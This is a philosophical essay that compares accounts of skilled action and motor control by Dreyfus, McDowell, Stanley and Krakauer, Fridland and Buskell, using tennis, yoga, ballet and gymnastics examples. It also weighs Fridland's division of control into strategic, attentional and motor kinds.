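A ball rolls toward the valley floor because of the slope beneath it, without needing information about where the floor is. Similarly, the brain's landscape gives the player not only "hot" or "cold" but also the direction in which she would get hotter, and nobody has to know where the hottest point is.

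This solves the puzzle about the game, but it does not eliminate representation as completely as Dreyfus wants. The valley lies where it does because certain movements went well in the past. Dreyfus concedes that the attractor could be called a representation in a very weak sense, since it incorporates past experience and leads to action on that basis. On this model, a player with a bad habit has a valley in the wrong place, and it is reasonable to call that an inaccuracy. The model clearly does not require the player to consult a description of the goal, but Stanley's expert does not consult one either. The model's connection to what the player feels is also a conjecture, since Dreyfus writes only that the player "presumably" senses the brain's tendency towards low energy as a tension.

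### When a movement in flow counts as an action

If the situation draws the player's arm into position, it may seem wrong to say that she moved it. Searle argued that only an intention could make the difference between moving one's arm and having it moved by an electrode in the brain. Dreyfus agrees that the person with the electrode does nothing, but he thinks that the tennis player is letting the situation move her, which is not compulsion. He gives two conditions for movements in flow to be a person's actions:

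1. She can stop what she is doing if she wills to.
2. The gestalt formed by her and her situation causes her movements, so that she experiences the situation as drawing the appropriate action out of her.

The first condition is control in Frankfurt's sense, like that of a coasting driver who could step in. Dreyfus also leaves the agent in control of whether to act, since he accepts that there is always an "I" who plans and starts an overall action such as eating dinner or going for a walk. Fridland uses "control" to mean the shaping of the movement. This falls under the second condition, where the person and the situation shape the movement together. Some readers find this too passive, and Gehrman and Schwenkler admit in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence* that his experts can start to look like iron filings near a magnet.

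Fast movements are a problem for the first condition. A gymnast in mid-somersault cannot stop, so the most skilled part of her routine would not count as her own action. Dreyfus could say that she was able to stop before she took off, or that in the air she can still change how she lands. Both replies weaken the condition, and the second makes it depend on control over details, which was supposed to be a separate matter.

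The conditions also do not require skill. Someone who drums her fingers during a dull lecture can stop at will, and may well feel that the boredom draws the movement out of her. The conditions distinguish what people do from what happens to them, but to distinguish an expert from a beginner, Dreyfus has to go back to the learning that determined what each feels drawn to do.

### The exchange with McDowell

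In his 2005 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, Dreyfus criticised John McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994). McDowell had argued that human perception already involves concepts, so that what people perceive is the sort of thing they can judge and reason about. *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority* (Zahavi 2012) explains that Dreyfus called this view the Myth of the Mental and held that people share non-conceptual coping skills with infants and higher animals. He pictured these skills as the ground floor of a building and reasoning as the upper storeys.

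McDowell replied that Dreyfus had misunderstood him. Dreyfus took concepts to be general and the mind to stand back from action. McDowell thought a concept could be specific to one situation, and that the mind was at work in unreflective action too. A person who sees a shade of colour she has no name for can still remember it and reason about it. Likewise, an adult who catches something without thinking does so as someone who could give a reason for catching it.

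In 2007, Dreyfus accepted both corrections and McDowell's diagnosis of why the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch had trouble throwing. McDowell conceded less. He agreed that a theory of agency must make room for flow but maintained that his own already did, according to Christensen's review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, Joseph Schear's 2013 edited volume on the debate.

McDowell and Dreyfus still disagreed about what happens in a person who is not reflecting. McDowell held that an "I do" accompanies every action, even when the agent pays no attention to it. Dreyfus answered that the capacity for self-awareness need not always be operating just because people sometimes exercise it. He now distinguished involvement, in which a person may be watching what she does, from absorption, in which she has no sense of herself at all. His examples include Jean-Paul Sartre's description of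 running after a streetcar with no thought of an "I", and Homer's warriors, whose arms shoot out to the food in front of them. He conceded that Martin Heidegger, one of the philosophers he relied on most, might be on McDowell's side.

The philosopher Sean Kelly, whom Gehrman and Schwenkler quote, compares McDowell's kind of inference to that of a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he looks. The comparison shows that the inference is weak, but Dreyfus has trouble establishing the opposite for the same reason. A person cannot check by reflection what her experience is like when she is not reflecting.

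Zahavi asks whether absorbed coping, on Dreyfus's account, involves any experience. Dreyfus likened it to an airport radio beacon that gives a pilot no signal unless the plane strays off course, and he compared Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers. If absorbed coping involves no experience, nobody can describe it from experience, and Dreyfus loses his main evidence.

The question also affects his account of control. In his 2002 essay, the player feels a tension and corrects her swing while she remains absorbed. In his 2007 essay, the brain sends an alarm when something goes wrong, the performer starts to attend to what she is doing, and her performance drops from expertise to competence. A gymnast on a beam is always slightly off balance. If every wobble set off the alarm, she would never be absorbed, so Dreyfus needs to distinguish deviations that the body corrects while she stays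 absorbed from those that interrupt her absorption. He does not say in either essay how to tell them apart.

Sachs (2014), in another review of the volume, reports that by 2013 Dreyfus was accusing McDowell of the "Myth of the Pervasiveness of the Mental" and McDowell was accusing Dreyfus of the "Myth of the Mind as Detached". Each thought the other had not fully escaped Descartes's separation of mind from world.

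McDowell's main claim about skill in that volume is that experts know what they are doing. A baseball player who throws to first base knows that he is trying to get a runner out, even if he is not attending to the throw. Christensen objects that such banal facts leave out the detailed sensitivities that explain why a player made a particular movement at a particular time. Stanley's account of the drop shot left out the same thing. Concepts as specific as McDowell's might in principle cover even the angle of the wrist, but he would have to show that the player has them and that they guide her movement.

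On this point Dreyfus has the advantage over McDowell, but his position depends on experts' reports of what performing is like. Christensen notes that many cricket batsmen strongly felt that they kept their eye on the ball, though experiments showed that they did not. If experts can be wrong about where they are looking, they can also be wrong about whether the situation drew out their movements or something in their minds directed them.

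### Deliberation, and the reply to Gobet

Dreyfus accepts that experts sometimes think about what they are doing. In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), he calls it invaluable to monitor one's own activity when solving problems, learning a new skill or receiving coaching, although he thinks this reduces a performance to competence at best. In 2002 he wrote that he deliberates only when coping is blocked, and that even then other coping continues in the background. For example, a driver whose brakes suddenly feel soft may have to think about what to do, but she keeps steering.

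In 2018 the psychologist Fernand Gobet criticised the Dreyfus brothers for holding that experts act purely by intuition. He cited research on chess, begun by Adriaan de Groot in the 1940s, in which experts searched through possible moves when they needed to. Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, called this a caricature of the brothers' view. They pointed to a section of the brothers' book *Mind Over Machine* (1986) on "deliberative rationality", the thinking of an expert who is unsure what to do in a situation similar to earlier ones. They also quoted the book's summary of expertise, according to which experts do not solve problems or make decisions "when things are proceeding normally".

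In the book's chess example, a master senses an opportunity that he cannot fully see, so he calculates a sequence of moves to reach a position he can judge by intuition. Stuart Dreyfus had discussed de Groot in 1982, arguing that looking ahead works in chess because a future position is as complete and as meaningful to the player as the present one. He warned against assuming that skilled people in other fields look ahead in the same way.

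The reply succeeds against the view that Gobet attributed to the brothers, but it depends heavily on the word "normally". The master who senses an opportunity is not blocked, so Stuart Dreyfus allows for more deliberation than his brother did in 2002. If a situation counts as normal only when an expert has no need to think, no evidence about how often experts think could count against the model. It would be more informative to say in advance which situations are normal, for instance those in which a player has time to think but recognises a familiar type of position. The allowance makes little difference for the tennis player, because a low bounce gives her no time to deliberate about her wrist.

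## Fridland's objection that both accounts reduce control to mechanism

Stanley and Dreyfus disagree about whether experts use knowledge of facts, but Fridland thinks they make the same mistake about control. Her argument in *They’ve lost control* is roughly as follows.

1. A theory of skill must explain control.
2. Control seems intelligent, and it fits in with personal-level states such as the performer's goals.
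3. Stanley leaves control to motor acuity, and Dreyfus leaves it to the way a trained brain and body respond to a situation. Each describes a process that is passive, mechanistic and automatic.
4. A process of that description does not explain why control seems intelligent or how it fits in with the performer's goals.
5. So neither Stanley nor Dreyfus explains control, and neither has an adequate theory of skill.

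Fridland's objection depends on what "mechanistic" means, and her later paper is more exact about this. In *Skill and motor control*, Fridland (2016) takes Stanley and Krakauer to imply that one could explain acuity fully by mentioning only its causal relations to what the agent knows. A doorbell is mechanistic in roughly this sense, because a visitor's reason for calling explains why she pressed the button but makes no difference to the sound. Fridland cannot be objecting to the claim that muscles and neurons produce movement, since everyone in this dispute accepts it. She also doesn't object to automatic processes as such, since she thinks they can be intelligent.

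### The yoga student who knows the angle

Fridland argues partly from silence that Stanley leaves control to acuity. She points out that he never explains how knowing a proposition would govern the details of carrying out an action, and that he and Krakauer mention fine-grained control only where they discuss acuity. Her inference is reasonable, since Stanley and Krakauer credit knowledge with selecting actions and admit that they have not worked out exactly how it does even that.

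Their evidence about acuity further weakens their account. In one experiment they cite, people practised detecting motion too weak for them to notice, and afterwards did better with motion they could notice. Perceptual ability can therefore improve without attention, and since they compare motor acuity to perceptual ability, motor acuity should be able to as well. They also cite work by Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer in which healthy people adapted their movements to a disturbance even though adapting went against their intentions. If acuity improves without attention and regardless of what a person intends, it is poorly suited to explain movements that people refine through attention and that serve their intentions.

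The second finding, however, may not concern acuity. Krakauer and his colleagues introduced the term in 2012 for the slow reduction of variability, which they distinguished from a faster kind of learning that removes systematic errors in adaptation experiments. An archer needs the slow kind if her arrows scatter all over the target, and the fast kind if they all land to the left. Adaptation against a person's will is an example of the fast kind, so it doesn't show whether acuity can serve a person's aims.

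But if acuity contains no intelligence, all the intelligence in a skilled action must come from knowledge. Fridland concludes, in a passage that Buskell quotes in *How to be Skilful*, that this intelligence will be no different from that of "unpracticed, intentional actions". This does not yet follow, because on Stanley's account an expert normally knows much more than a beginner, so the expert's actions can be more intelligent too. To support the conclusion, Fridland needs a case in which someone already has the relevant knowledge and still has something to practise.

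Fridland's example is a yoga student who knows that her knee should be at 90 degrees. Because the student can sometimes put it there, Fridland grants that she thinks of the position under a practical mode of presentation. Hannah, who had only watched John ride past on his bicycle, lacked that mode of presentation. The yoga student seems to have everything she needs by Stanley's standards, but she keeps practising to reach the position more exactly. Fridland finds it far from obvious how knowing a fairly general proposition could account for that improvement.

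Stanley could answer that the student lacks a different fact. She could easily think her knee is at a right angle when it is at 100 degrees. A teacher who tells her to bend it further informs her about her own knee, and with practice she may come to feel the error herself. This would be factual knowledge about the details of the pose.

The answer explains part of the improvement but probably not all of it. If the student has a mirror with the correct angle marked on the glass, she knows where her knee should be and can see where it is. She may still bend it too far, or let it drift as her thigh tires, and practice will reduce these errors even though she was never mistaken about the angle.

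A more ambitious answer would make the knowledge itself finer. In *Know How*, Stanley says that when we judge that John plays Chopin better than Mary, we are comparing the ways in which they know how to play. Similarly, the student might know a better way of doing the pose in June than she did in January. Fridland notes that Pavese goes further and holds that every variation in a movement corresponds to a difference in what the agent knows. Stanley and Krakauer did not take this approach, because they had already assigned such details to acuity. Finer knowledge also explains the student's improvement only if she has it before she improves. If she learns the better way by managing to do it, something else must explain how she managed.

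Yoga is a favourable example for Fridland because a pose leaves time to attend to it. In *Yoga From the Mat Up*, McIlwain and Sutton describe even experts' practice as mindful, and argue that practitioners need mental access to their movements while they perform them. This supports her view that people refine skills through attention. It also gives Stanley some support, since McIlwain and Sutton study how teachers' words affect students' bodies, and those words often convey facts. A gymnast in mid-somersault has much less time to attend to the movement or to a teacher's words.

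### Whether an intelligent skill can have an unintelligent part

Buskell calls Stanley and Krakauer's view a "prompt and play" account, in which knowledge prompts an action that then unfolds mechanically. He thinks it cannot explain improvisation, such as Roger Federer's shot in the semi-final of the 2009 US Open, when he could not get behind the ball and so hit it backwards through his legs. On Buskell's reading, Stanley and Krakauer would have to say that players know an enormous amount, enough to cover every such shot.

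The label is unfair in one respect, because Stanley and Krakauer's tennis player can change her mind in mid-rally, so the prompting need not stop when the playing starts. Federer also need not have known beforehand that his only chance was to hit the ball through his legs. He could have realised it on the way to the ball. But most spectators could have realised the same thing, and few of them could have made the shot. The realisation explains why he tried it, but the timing and the angle of the racket still depend on acuity.

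Practice also adds to what a person knows. Stanley and Krakauer imagine healthy people learning to use an unfamiliar tool, some of whom notice that it works better with the arm held a certain way. They can remember this and use it the next time. In *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport*, a comment on their paper, Toner (2014) finds their argument compelling and applies it to athletes who are still improving. So why experts go on practising is not a serious problem for Stanley, because there is always more to find out. The yoga student shows only that practice involves more than finding things out.

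Stanley and Krakauer have another reply, which is that a skill can be intelligent even if one of its components is not. If Fridland argues otherwise, she might seem to mistake a component for the whole, as they think neuroscientists do. They point out that telling someone the colour of a desk plainly manifests knowledge, although it depends on perceptual acuity, which is not knowledge. A mathematician's explicit decisions likewise depend on a great deal of processing she is unaware of.

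They are right about wholes and parts, and the reply would defeat an argument that inferred an unintelligent skill directly from an unintelligent component. Fridland's argument doesn't need that inference. She argues that the details of a movement fit the performer's goals, and that anyone who divides skill into two components has to explain how. The desk example is easy to explain, because the speaker sees the colour and reports it. For skilled movement, Stanley and Krakauer write only that the musician or athlete uses knowledge of the score or the game "to dictate to" the automatic components.

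Suppose a pianist reads that a passage should be soft. If her knowledge of the score dictates how hard she strikes the keys, the motor process must run differently for "soft" than for "very soft". The process would then depend on what she knows, unlike the doorbell's sound, which does not depend on the visitor's reasons. If the process runs the same way for both markings, her knowledge does not dictate how hard she strikes the keys. Stanley and Krakauer can hardly want that result, so they should say that acuity is sensitive to knowledge.

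Stanley and Krakauer could say this without contradicting their paper. They deny that acuity is knowledge, which is a weaker claim than saying it is unintelligent or unaffected by the agent's aims. A tennis player's attention is not knowledge either, yet it follows what she wants to find out. Fridland reads them more strictly, as holding that knowledge is "entirely responsible" for the intelligence of skill. That reading fits Stanley's earlier intellectualism, but it attributes a stronger claim to him and Krakauer than they needed in 2013. Krakauer later moved away from a sharp division, arguing in *The intelligent reflex* (2019) that knowledge-that can become part of very fast responses.

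Stanley might also accept the result that Fridland finds unacceptable, that two people who know the same things act equally intelligently even if one is more precise. This is believable for some kinds of precision. A drug that steadied an archer's hands would make her shoot better but not more intelligently. It is harder to believe of Gabby Douglas's recovery from a slip on the beam, where the right correction depends on both how she slipped and what she means to do next.

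### Dreyfus, passivity and practice

The charge of mechanism against Dreyfus starts from his own description of the absorbed tennis player's experience, which his 2002 essay calls passive, though not compelled. He uses Freeman's model of the brain to explain how this could happen, and he calls the changes in its connections Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

Fridland argues that Dreyfus's account leaves skilled action to subpersonal mechanisms. If experts do not think, calculate or follow rules, she asks, how do they "do all the fancy things that they do"? She acknowledges that Dreyfus would not call his view mechanistic, but claims that mechanism follows from it. She also thinks his appeal to experience proves little on this point, because it shows only that experts do not seem to themselves to be following rules.

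The charge of passivity is only partly fair. In the same essay Dreyfus says it is crucial that the agent does not simply receive and process input, because she is already set to respond to things and sees them from a certain perspective. He finds something similar in the more sophisticated neural networks. Their hidden nodes, which lie between input and output, are already in some state of activation when new input arrives, and the output depends on that state as well as on the input. Dreyfus suggests that this state might correspond to the expectations and perspective an expert brings to a situation. A player could therefore respond to the same ball with different strokes, depending on what had led up to it.

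This helps Dreyfus explain how a response could fit a person's goals. But the hidden state reflects what has happened so far, and after the same rally one player could intend to lob and another to play a drop shot. Dreyfus would still need to explain how an intention changes the state of the network.

Dreyfus's remarks about practice are more vulnerable. He says a tennis player may consciously want to get better, but she does not try to tell ever more subtle situations apart and would not know how to try. In his view, we can say only that she must be involved and practise a lot. After that, he writes, "The body takes over and does the rest". Fridland's yoga student is a direct counterexample to this as a general claim, because she picks out one joint and one angle and works on them deliberately.

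Dreyfus could reply that the student is not yet an expert, and that he has always accepted that learners follow instructions. So Fridland needs examples of experts who practise in the same way. She quotes Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional dancer, on how much effort, concentration and thought it takes to improve after reaching a high level. If expertise consists of having the right response ready for each situation, it is puzzling that experts still work so hard at responses they already have.

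In an earlier paper, *Skill learning and conceptual thought*, Fridland observes that people commonly keep practising something they can already do, and that this surprises nobody. They often care about the manner of doing it as well as the result. A dancer wants to waltz elegantly, even if that doesn't help her finish the dance any sooner. Fridland connects this interest with an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, in which chimpanzees and children watched someone open a locked box with a series of movements, one of them useless. Once the chimpanzees saw that the movement was useless, they left it out, while the children went on copying it. Fridland suggests that the same concern with means may drive people to perfect their skills. The connection is a conjecture, since a child who copies a pointless step is not refining it. But her general observation about practice seems right,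 and it counts against any account on which practice is just repetition until the result is reliable.

Buskell thinks Fridland relies too heavily on a single article, and cites an essay from 2000 in which Dreyfus says more about practice. There Dreyfus says that gradual refinement takes a motivation to keep improving, a willingness to take risks, and high standards for what counts as doing something right. His example is musicians who cultivate their sensitivity to pitch. This account fits the yoga student much better than the idea that the body does the rest on its own. It is also in some tension with the 2002 essay, because a musician who cultivates her ear is surely trying to hear finer differences.

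One could instead add a stage above expertise. In a 2021 chapter, Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus describe a sixth stage, mastery, which highly motivated performers can reach. Buskell had already argued that a further level would not solve the problem, and he seems right. If experts practise to become masters, one can still ask what they are changing when they practise and why masters keep practising.

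Dreyfus's opponents have not settled the matter either. In *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How*, Najenson and Fresco count the role of practice among the open problems, both for those who think knowledge-how is propositional and for those who deny it. Another is how a performer's information relates to the variability of her movements. The yoga student raises both problems, since she has the information about her knee and is practising to make its position vary less.

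### Directed discontent

Buskell defends Dreyfus mainly by arguing that Fridland mistakes the kind of account Dreyfus is giving. On Buskell's reading, Dreyfus wants to show how people can sense that one thing is better than another, and act on it, without reflecting on rules. When Dreyfus writes of "forces" that draw an expert to act, he is describing how such evaluations motivate her, not offering a hypothesis about what causes her muscles to contract.

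He elaborates on this with an idea that Erik Rietveld developed from Ludwig Wittgenstein. People standing in a lift keep a suitable distance from one another without deliberating, and someone who stands too close has got it wrong even if nobody could state the rule. In *Situated normativity*, Rietveld (2008) uses the term "directed discontent" for the unreflective reaction that helps people get such things right. In his example, an architect looks at the design of a door and sees at once that it is too high. The architect can say "Too high!" or show it with a gesture, but need not have a particular height in mind, such as 14.8 feet.

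The idea improves on a bare reflex because the architect's reaction is already an evaluation with a direction. He feels that the door should come down. Buskell suggests that experts refine this kind of sensitivity through practice, which gives Dreyfus a plausible account of why they keep practising. As a student improves, a knee at 85 degrees starts to feel wrong, when earlier she would have noticed only a much larger error. The idea also covers opportunities, as when a hockey player notices that the goalkeeper has left part of the net open and feels drawn to shoot.

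Buskell also reports Rietveld's 2012 reply to critics who think that "Hebbian" learning means hard-wiring. Rietveld takes Dreyfus to be roughly describing a changing process in the brain that makes flexible skill possible only together with the body and its surroundings, rather than a circuit that practice fixes and that then produces the same response every time. This is convincing as a reading of Dreyfus, since Freeman's valleys and basins were never supposed to work like a switch. It answers the charge that Dreyfus makes skilled movement rigid. But a process could be flexible, as a river is when it changes course around a fallen tree, and still be insensitive to what the agent wants.

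Buskell's defence preserves a good idea of Dreyfus's, but it is harder to accept as an interpretation of the 2002 essay because it sets aside some of what Dreyfus wrote. Dreyfus says at the start that skilled action can be "described and explained" without representations. He presents Freeman's theory as an explanation of how the brain could control goal-directed behaviour, and he says that a person acts in flow only if she and her situation together cause her movements. These are causal claims, as Buskell partly concedes. He cites Sebastian Gardner's criticism that Dreyfus often slides from arguments about what understanding the world requires into claims about how the mind must be built.

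Directed discontent also doesn't explain how sensing that something is wrong leads to correcting it. The architect can take all afternoon to lower the door and can redraw it several times, but Douglas has to feel the wobble and correct it in a single movement. Buskell describes a devoted listener to classical music who can hear precisely when an orchestra is out of tune but cannot play or tune an instrument. She has almost no control over what she hears, beyond switching off the recording or leaving the concert. Buskell therefore adds a second capacity, which he calls opportunistic robustness, to turn a sense of what is wrong into a suitable response. Dreyfus would need something like it too, and it is the part of a correction that Fridland was asking about.

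### Whether the three are answering the same question

Stanley and Krakauer could show that skill depends on knowledge of facts without explaining any particular movement. Dreyfus mainly wanted to do without representations, whereas Fridland asks what accounts for the details of a performance. She does not assume that the performer's intention contains those details, and she says that her use of "knowledge" does not favour the propositional view, so neither Stanley nor Dreyfus can dismiss her question as loaded.

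Stanley and Dreyfus could still reply that control is not their question, but only Stanley can do so with much success. Fridland's objection does not affect his claim that skill requires knowledge. His difficulty begins when he and Krakauer say what else skill consists of, because acuity is the only other component they offer, and control must then belong to either knowledge or acuity. The reply is harder for Dreyfus to make, because his essay is subtitled "The relevance of phenomenology to scientific explanation" and he chose a tennis swing, with the racket finding its own best angle, to show what his account could explain.

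As Buskell presents it, Fridland's argument is that Stanley and Dreyfus lack the resources to explain control, which is a stronger claim than that their accounts are incomplete. The argument does not establish this, because it concerns the processes as they describe them, and a fuller description of the same processes might explain control. In Freeman's model, for instance, a player's decision to lob might reshape the landscape of her brain activity so that the nearest valley led to a lob. Her arm would then move towards a goal she had chosen, by the same process that Fridland calls mechanistic. Dreyfus never worked this out, and he might have resisted giving the decision such a large role, but Fridland would have to show that no such explanation is possible.

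## Fridland's alternative of three kinds of control

In *They've lost control*, Fridland follows her criticism by dividing control into strategic, attentional and motor control, and she holds that all three are part of what skill is. She intends this division to show how the details of a movement can fit a performer's goals even though the performer does not decide most of them.

### A weak backhand

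Suppose a tennis player knows that her opponent has a weak backhand. Strategic control is her use of goals, plans and strategies to guide how she acts on such knowledge. She might hit several shots in a row to that side, or serve hard to it and prepare for a predictable return. She need not have put the plan into words. Buskell, who uses this example in *How to be Skilful*, says that she may only have noticed the backhand faltering, but could answer at once if asked why she kept hitting there. Strategic control therefore depends on her reasons. Fridland says that it "does not automate", because it concerns global features of a performance, such as how an athlete should save energy over a long tournament.

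Attentional control is the trained selection of what to look at or listen for, given the performer's plan. Our player needs to see early whether her opponent is running round the ball to play a forehand instead. A beginner with the same plan may watch only the ball. With practice the looking becomes automatic, but it still depends on what the player is trying to do. If she decided to attack the forehand, she would look for something else. In *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu describes something similar in people who search for anomalies to make medical judgments. They intend the search but not each movement of their eyes, and learning changes how much of the search is automatic.

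Motor control determines exactly how the player adjusts her stroke while making it. If the opponent's return stays low, for example, her wrist drops to get under it. Buskell takes Fridland to mean that such adjustments are automatic in that they are too fast for thought, although the player may once have practised them slowly and attentively. They depend directly on details such as the height of the ball, but also on the plan. On Fridland's account, the right motor routines follow from the player starting the action and attending selectively, without her choosing them one by one. Fridland (2017) later argued at length that these routines remain sensitive to her intentions.

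It is less obvious how practice improves strategic control, because a person can learn much about strategy from a book. Fridland (2021), in *Skill and strategic control*, answers by separating strategic control from strategic knowledge. Even spectators can have strategic knowledge, and someone who knows every batting statistic in baseball may still bat very badly. Strategic control develops only through practice, and it makes skilled people better at forming the right intentions as well as at carrying them out.

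Fridland's evidence includes research on mental rehearsal, in which people practise a movement only in imagination. Experienced performers gain more from it than beginners do. If rehearsal mainly taught general facts about what to do, beginners should gain at least as much, since they have more of these facts to learn. Fridland concludes that rehearsal refines something that experience has already built. This is plausible, but experts also rehearse this way more often, so part of their advantage may come from practice at imagining.

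The distinction changes what the tennis example shows. Anyone in the stands may know that the opponent's backhand is weak, but the practised player can also turn this fact into a plan she can carry out, and alter the plan as the two of them move around the court. Saving energy over a tournament now looks like a poor example of strategic control, because a coach who has never played could work out much of the plan for doing so.

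### The verdict on Dreyfus and Stanley

Fridland concludes that Dreyfus can account for none of the three kinds of control, and that Stanley has difficulty accounting for attentional and motor control.

Dreyfus thinks an expert can pursue a strategy just by doing in each situation what has worked before. But suppose a friend tells our player about her opponent's weak backhand just before she meets him for the first time. She cannot have learned anything about him from her past successes, yet the remark changes how she plays from the first point. Dreyfus could say that the remark makes the backhand corner solicit her shots. In that case, a fact she has only heard about guides her play, which is what Stanley would say. Fridland also endorses Juan Pablo Bermúdez's argument that an expert faced with many competing things to respond to needs an organising intention to both stay on task and remain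 flexible.

Dreyfus accounts for attention and movement better than the verdict suggests. His expert driver sees what matters on a wet curve without having to choose what to look at, and his idea of maximal grip at least begins to explain why the wrist drops as far as it does. But Fridland defines attentional control as selection in the light of goals, plans and strategies, so an account without represented goals can hardly meet her definition. It would be fairer to say that Dreyfus describes trained attention and bodily adjustment but does not explain how they serve a plan. Like Fridland, Toner, Montero and Moran find little room for thought in his account. In *Considering the role of cognitive control*, they take him and his brother to hold that non-cognitive responses guide expert performance.

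Stanley can easily explain the plan against the backhand, and in 2021 Fridland credited him with a persuasive defence of the role of thinking in skill. Attentional control is harder for him to explain. He could say that the player knows where to look, since he counts knowing where as knowledge of a fact. But Dayer and Jennings point out that higher-level cognition, in which they include top-down attention, covers more than knowledge-that. Showing that trained looking is intelligent would therefore not show that it is knowledge.

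The case of the cricket batsmen who felt sure that they kept their eye on the ball, but did not, makes the problem worse. Stanley denies that Irina, the skater with mistaken beliefs about her jump, knows how to do a Salchow. The batsmen look in useful places but are wrong about where they look, so by similar reasoning they do not know where to look. Practice trained the batsmen's eyes, whereas a neurological abnormality explains Irina's jump. Stanley might appeal to that difference, but he would have to explain why training turns a correct eye movement into knowledge when the person's belief about it is false. His theory with Williamson covers what the batsmen learn from the bowler's arm once they are looking at it, but not what directs their eyes there.

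On motor control Fridland's verdict seems right, because Stanley has little to offer there beyond acuity.

### Cues that are both verbal and automatic

Buskell accepts much of Fridland's picture but thinks she divides the kinds of control in the wrong way. His main example comes from Montero, who reports from her own career that ballet dancers silently remind themselves while performing to do things such as keep an arm up at a certain point. Buskell calls this discursive cuing. A dancer has repeated the phrase so often in rehearsal that it comes to her automatically at the right moment. But it has propositional content, and it works only because she notices it and turns her attention to her arm.

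The philosopher Andy Clark calls experts "doubly expert" because they are good at the task and at using words to keep themselves performing well. Buskell adds a remark by Gabby Douglas, who said that after a slip at the 2012 Olympic trials she told herself to grab the bar and finish the routine. He admits that such recollections are unreliable, but suggests that if she did tell herself this, it was to keep a small mistake from feeling like a disaster.

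These cues count against Fridland's claim about automaticity. She separates strategy from the automatic kinds of control because strategy deals with global matters, but a reminder about one arm at one moment is verbal and automatic without being global. Fridland could answer that only the dancer's decision in rehearsal to use the cue was strategic. But words would still be directing attention automatically during the performance, which would be enough to support Buskell's point.

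Fridland should stop using automaticity to tell the three kinds of control apart. Making a plan, selecting information and shaping a movement are different jobs, whether or not a person does them automatically. Pacherie and Mylopoulos (2021) are sympathetic to Fridland, but in *Beyond automaticity* they disagree with her on this point and hold that even strategic control can be automatic. They borrow an example from the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris. A seasoned journalist follows leads and interviews sources every day, so that part of her work is routine. But she has to think about how to conduct each interview, because what works with a pop star may fail with the Pope. Similarly, a tennis player might attack every new opponent's backhand out of habit but have to think about how to reach a particular opponent's. Buskell's objection therefore defeats one of Fridland's claims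 about strategic control, but not her division of control into three kinds.

Buskell also argues that attentional control sometimes collapses into motor control, so that attending to the situation and controlling the movement are no longer separate. His examples are a hockey player who pays close attention to how the puck sits on her stick as she prepares a wrist shot, and a gymnast who attends to the position of her limbs. This is less convincing, because the gymnast might feel her foot slip and still correct it badly. Buskell's own music lover is likewise sensitive to bad tuning but unable to correct it.

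The border between strategy and motor control may be harder to defend. Pacherie and Mylopoulos quote Rafael Nadal as saying that no two shots are identical, and that each requires a split-second decision about how, how hard and where to hit the ball. Fridland would count where to hit it as strategy and much of how to hit it as motor control, but Nadal describes a single decision. His description may be no more accurate than the batsmen's. But if the player's plan includes something about how hard to swing, strategy controls more of the movement than the example of saving energy suggested.

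### Poets and comedians

Buskell's remaining objection is that the three kinds of control may not cover every skill. He doubts that any of them fits a skilled comedy improviser. She cannot plan a performance that her partners may upset at any moment. Her attention cannot become automatic, because she has to keep following what the others say and testing possible jokes in her head. Her skill also doesn't seem to depend on precise movement. Writing poetry likewise requires no particular movement, since a poet can dictate a poem, write it out by hand or tap it in Morse code. Buskell calls such abilities semantic skills, because they involve handling words, diagrams or other things with meaning.

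The complaint about planning is the weakest. In Fridland's later account, strategic control is largely a matter of changing one's intentions appropriately. She says it is especially visible in team sports, where players cannot settle their actions in advance. An improviser who drops a joke because her partner has changed the scene does much the same thing. The improviser's attention may also be partly automatic, since an experienced comic can notice an opening without searching for it.

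However, Buskell is right about motor control. Fridland can reply that she was explaining bodily skill, and in 2021 she described the three kinds as components of "the control of bodily skill". That restriction is reasonable, but it means the division is not a theory of skill in general.

Later work suggests that part of Fridland's account can be extended to self-control. In *The skill of self-control*, Bermúdez (2021) uses models of layered control from research on movement, including later work by Fridland, to explain how people resist temptation. His example is Tom, who is saving for a house and sees a rare Burgundy on sale. Tom imagines opening the door of his new home, turns to his shopping list, and then telephones his husband, who tells him to leave the bottle alone. Tom's general intention to save money does not specify any of these steps, so he has to choose a strategy, notice whether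 it is working, and replace it if it is not.

Bermúdez also cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which young children could eat one treat at once or wait for two. Those told to think about a marshmallow's chewy sweetness waited less than five minutes on average, those told to think of it as a fluffy cloud waited 13, and those told to imagine it was only a picture waited 17. So how a person carries out an intention can matter a great deal even when doing so takes hardly any bodily skill. The case supports a layered account of control, although the fine detail in Tom's case lies more in managing his thoughts and attention than in moving his body.

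### Normative sensitivity and opportunistic robustness

Buskell would replace the three kinds of control with two broader features. Normative sensitivity is the trained ability to sense that something is wrong, could be better or offers an opportunity. The concept builds on Rietveld's directed discontent. Opportunistic robustness is the ability to respond well to what one senses, by keeping a performance on track and by taking unplanned opportunities.

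In our tennis player, Buskell would find both features in each of Fridland's kinds of control. She senses that her tactics are failing and changes them, senses that she is watching the wrong thing and looks elsewhere, and feels that her racket is too high and lowers it. Both features are also present when a philosopher notices a weak step in an argument and writes an effective reply. Buskell therefore regards Fridland's three kinds as the form that his two features take in bodily skills.

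Buskell's account covers more skills than Fridland's and says more about what practice improves. A student learns both to notice smaller faults and to correct them. But opportunistic robustness explains little about control. Buskell says that it consists of the structures that realise these capabilities, without saying what the structures are. Saying that the player's wrist dropped by the right amount because she has a robust ability to make suitable corrections just describes her success again. His account of Angela Hewitt's piano playing has the same weakness. It is true that she makes finer distinctions than he does and responds to them more reliably, but this is close to what he set out to explain.

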